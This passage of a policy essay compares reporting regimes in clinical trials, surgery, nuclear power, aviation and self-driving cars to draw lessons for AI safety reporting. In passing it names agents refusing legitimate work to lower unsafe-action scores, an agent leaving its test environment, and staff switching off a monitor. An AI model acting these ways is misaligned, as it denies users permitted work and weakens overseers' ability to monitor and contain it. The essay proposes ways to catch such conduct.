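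Marchi and Hamilton also used a statistical check that an auditor could adopt. Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many large sets of real measurements start with a 1, and fewer than 5% start with a 9. Made-up numbers often don't follow this pattern. A mismatch gives the auditor a reason to look more closely, though it doesn't prove that anyone lied. The check needs hundreds of figures that vary widely in size, so it might suit logs of agent activity but not a short table of percentages.

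### Clinical trial results and the effect of a letter

Companies and researchers have often left disappointing clinical trials unpublished, which makes medicines look better than they are. A 2007 US law required the sponsors of many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of finishing. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until a detailed rule took effect in 2017. Sponsors who don't comply can be fined more than $10,000 a day for each trial.

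Sponsors still missed the legal deadline for posting results for most clinical trials. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined all 4,209 trials they could identify as due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 63.8% of these trials, but only 40.9% met the deadline. The on-time rate had stopped improving more than a year earlier, and trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate, at 31.4%.

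The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can impose the fines, had sent very few warnings. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, obtained all 57 preliminary letters about missing results that the agency sent from 2013 to April 2021. By that August, more than 90% of the recipients had posted the missing information, typically about three weeks after the letter. The FDA chose whom to write to, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. But the letters probably prompted the posting, since these sponsors had already missed a legal deadline and typically acted soon after being warned.

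British universities responded to pressure on a larger scale. In January 2019 a parliamentary committee wrote to more than 50 universities and other public bodies, telling them to post overdue drug trial results on the European register by the summer. It also announced a public hearing where those that persistently failed to report would have to explain why. *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) tracked 20 major universities, which had posted an average of 29% of their due results in October 2018 and 91% in June 2021.

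Campaigners were also pressing the universities at the time, and Keestra and colleagues' work was itself part of a campaign. The letter is still the most likely cause, because the universities improved where it told them to but neglected the American register, which it didn't mention. In October 2020 they had posted results for only 10.2% of their trials on that register, though the law didn't require results for many of them.

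American enforcement of trial reporting rules has become more active but is still mild. The FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the rules still had no reported results, and in March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* reports 232 preliminary letters since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. Two more companies received noncompliance letters in October, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting* (2026).

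RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* found no sign of a fine in the previous five years. The maximum fine has risen with inflation to $14,724 per study per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. A sponsor that posted results a year late could therefore owe about $5.4 million, but so far sponsors have had little reason to expect a fine.

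Sponsors report trial results much more reliably when they need something from the regulator. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind newly approved neuropsychiatric drugs, which companies needed the FDA's permission to sell. The share of trials with posted results rose from 10% for those before the 2007 law to 100% for those it covered. Posting can still be slow. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 took longer on average to post results than the one year the law allows.

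DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to report than those with few, so experienced companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would probably file on time. The British universities are a better guide to what could go wrong, because they did little beyond what somebody was going to check. A regulator that asks an AI company for "information on safety testing" will get whatever is easiest to supply. It will probably get the share of models tested before internal use if it asks for that figure, sets a deadline, and publishes a list of the companies that haven't answered.

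### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

Even an accurate number can do harm if a company can improve it by choosing whom to count. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took hard cases wouldn't look worse.

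Early studies of New York found large improvements among patients who had surgery, but they left out the people surgeons had declined to operate on.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 800 healthier patients, of whom 2% die, and 200 sicker ones, of whom 10% die. The death rate is 36 in 1,000, or 3.6%. The next year the surgeon turns away half of the sicker patients, and the rate falls to 26 in 900, or 2.9%. But if 20 of the 100 rejected patients die without the operation, when only 10 would have died with it, total deaths rise from 36 to 46. Adjusting for illness would fix the rate only if the state's data captured everything that made those patients sicker, but surgeons can see things in an examination that no database records.

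In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) solved the problem by following elderly heart attack patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Heart attacks are emergencies, so surgeons had little influence over who was in this group. The researchers then compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

The group of patients receiving bypass surgery became about 4% to 5% less ill, measured by their hospital use in the previous year, while heart attack patients in general did not. The report cards also led to more operations, and all the additional ones were on healthier patients. Among sicker patients, the rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks also increased. Their death rate rose in one version of the analysis,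 but in another the increase was not statistically significant.

The report cards did some good, since more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data end in 1994, so the study can't show whether surgeons later found better ways to improve their results. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) concludes from this and later work that surgeons improve, and also become choosier about patients, only when the cards are public. Keeping the figures private would therefore prevent the improvement as well as the patient selection.

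An AI company could do something similar with distressed users. If it had to publish the number of suicides among its active users, the easiest way to lower the figure would be to close the accounts of people who mentioned suicide. Some of them would lose a source of support, and any suicides among them would no longer be counted. To prevent this, the metric should cover everyone who used the product in the past year, including people whose accounts the company closed. Similarly, the rate of unsafe actions should cover every task customers gave an agent, with refusals listed separately, so a company can't improve its score by having the agent refuse difficult but legitimate work.

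### Nuclear and aviation incident reports

Incident reports need to differ from reports of death rates or emissions, because investigators want to know how each incident happened. The American nuclear and aviation industries collect this information in nearly opposite ways.

Nuclear plant operators must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the most urgent events within an hour and of others within four or eight hours. Within 60 days, they must also send a written report on any event on a fixed list, such as a shutdown that the plant's operating rules required, even if nobody was hurt. The report gives the cause, the possible consequences, similar past events and the planned repairs, and the commission normally publishes it under the plant's name. Inspectors based at each plant provide a second source of information.

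Mandatory reporting produces a fairly complete and comparable record of events an operator knows about, but it can miss a danger that nobody examines properly. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had, over several years, eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. The operator later admitted that its employees had misled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about their inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million.

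Aviation's confidential system grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after a misunderstanding about when the pilots could descend. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their mistakes, but many didn't want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

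Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew file roughly 100,000 reports each year. They describe confusing instructions, tiredness and near misses that don't appear in any official record. But people choose what to report, so the number of reports can't show how often something happens or which airline is safest. If reports about one runway rise from 200 to 400, mistakes there may have doubled, or people may just have become more willing to report them.

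| | Compulsory nuclear reports | Confidential aviation reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The company | Individual staff |
| What they report | Events on a fixed list | Anything they consider unsafe |
| Best at catching | Known equipment failures and breaches of operating limits | Human error and near misses |
| Likely to miss | Problems that nobody looked for, or that staff concealed | Events that nobody chose to report, and deliberate violations |
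| Can outsiders compare companies? | Yes, roughly | No |

There is no clean estimate of how many accidents either system prevented. The rules applied to every American reactor and pilot, which leaves no comparison group, and equipment and training also improved a great deal.

AI developers need both kinds of report. Under the nuclear model, a company would have to report every time an agent left its test environment, even if it did no damage. That would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which fell outside California's definition of a reportable incident. The confidential model would suit an engineer who knows that a colleague switched off a monitor to finish a test on time. SB 53 requires an anonymous channel, but those reports go to the company's own management and directors. The FAA's experience suggests that staff would report more to an outside body that can't punish them.

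### Disengagements and crashes

Automated vehicles are the case most like AI agents, because they are also software that acts in the world and sometimes needs a person to intervene. For years, California required companies testing these vehicles to report every "disengagement", meaning each time the software failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. The companies decided for themselves when safety had required a takeover.

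In its filing for 2018, Apple reported a disengagement about every 1.1 miles. It also gave a narrower count of "important" disengagements from July onwards, about one every 2,000 miles. The car may have improved during the year, but most of the difference came from what Apple counted.

A company could also improve its score by testing on empty roads, or by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. The reports also stopped when they would have mattered most to passengers. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, companies didn't have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs to offer the technology to the public.

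The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, chose to collect crash reports instead. Its June 2021 order covers crashes in which the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out a crash if its software had handed control back to the driver a second before impact.

Crashes are much easier to define than disengagements, and police, hospitals and other drivers often know about them. But the federal reports don't include the miles each fleet drove, so a company with ten crashes may be safer than one with two. Some carmakers also receive crash data from their vehicles automatically, while others have to wait for a customer to complain, so companies with better data can look less safe because they report more crashes.

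The robotaxi company Cruise was penalized for leaving the most important fact out of its crash reports. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA didn't mention the dragging, although the company had video of it. It later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000. California also suspended Cruise's driverless permits, which did more damage to the business than the fines because Cruise could no longer run its service there. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business about a year later.

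Both rules have since changed. The California DMV announced its replacement on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The department had proposed replacing disengagement counts with more precise measures, including the notices police issue when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies must now provide more data on system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. The department can respond by limiting a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive.

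An amendment that took effect in June 2025 loosened the federal rule. It gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes and exempted some minor crashes, such as those in which a partly automated car only needed a tow.

California's new data should be much harder to manipulate than disengagement counts. A police officer writes the traffic notice, a stranded car blocks the road in full view, and the mileage makes it possible to calculate incident rates. Nobody knows yet whether the new reports will make the cars safer. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a disengagement is an "unsafe action" as defined by its own staff, and the equivalent of a crash is a break-in at another company, which the victim may report even if the developer doesn't.

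### Which features went with real change

| Rule | Who defined the figure | Who could check it | Consequence of a bad or missing report | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety records | The government | Inspectors wrote the citations | Share price fell | Injuries fell by 13% |
| Toxic releases | The government, but plants estimated amounts | Monitors, for some chemicals | Bad publicity; wrong estimates were hard to prove | Reported releases fell more than some measured pollution |
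| US trial results | The government | Anyone could see a missing result | Almost none until a letter came | 40.9% on time in 2019; over 90% posted after a warning |
| British trial results | The European register | Anyone could see a missing result | A public hearing | Posting rose from 29% to 91% |
| Surgeon report cards | The state | The state, except for unrecorded illness | Damage to reputation | Sicker patients did worse |
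| Disengagements | Largely the company | Hardly anyone | Bad publicity | Figures that nobody could compare |

Common definitions seem necessary, since the disengagement counts were nearly useless without one, but they aren't enough. American trial sponsors had a precise rule from 2017 onward and mostly ignored its deadline. Both they and the British universities responded when an official noticed that a particular result was missing. In both cases, a credible threat of embarrassment or a fine achieved a lot, even though hardly anyone was embarrassed or fined.

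Outside verification explains much of the difference between the effects of reporting on mines and on toxic releases. The Gujarat pollution audits and the inspections under Sarbanes-Oxley also suggest that outside verification matters.

Publishing a figure prominently can do harm, because it strengthens whatever incentive the figure already creates. Mine owners, who couldn't choose which injuries to count, responded by making their mines safer. Surgeons could improve their figures by choosing their patients, and they became more selective. An AI company's most prominent figures should therefore be the ones whose denominator it can't control, such as all agent runs or all users.

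Because the six rules differ in many other ways, comparing them can't prove which feature mattered most. Only the mine and surgeon studies compared people covered by the rule with similar people who weren't.

The bigger limit is that these industries have long records of harms that are easy to count. Christensen and colleagues had 12 years of data and more than 20,000 mines. An AI company would need about 870 incidents before a new reporting rule and 750 after it to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the same 13% drop from random variation, assuming that incidents are independent and the amount of agent activity stays constant. OpenAI's 19 published cases, or even the 80 or so that California alleges, would be far too few.

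AI developers will therefore have to rely more on process metrics, such as the share of agent runs they monitor. In the mines, safety citations were a good process metric, since they and serious injuries fell by similar amounts. Nobody has yet shown that AI companies cause less harm when they monitor more of their agents or test more of their models.
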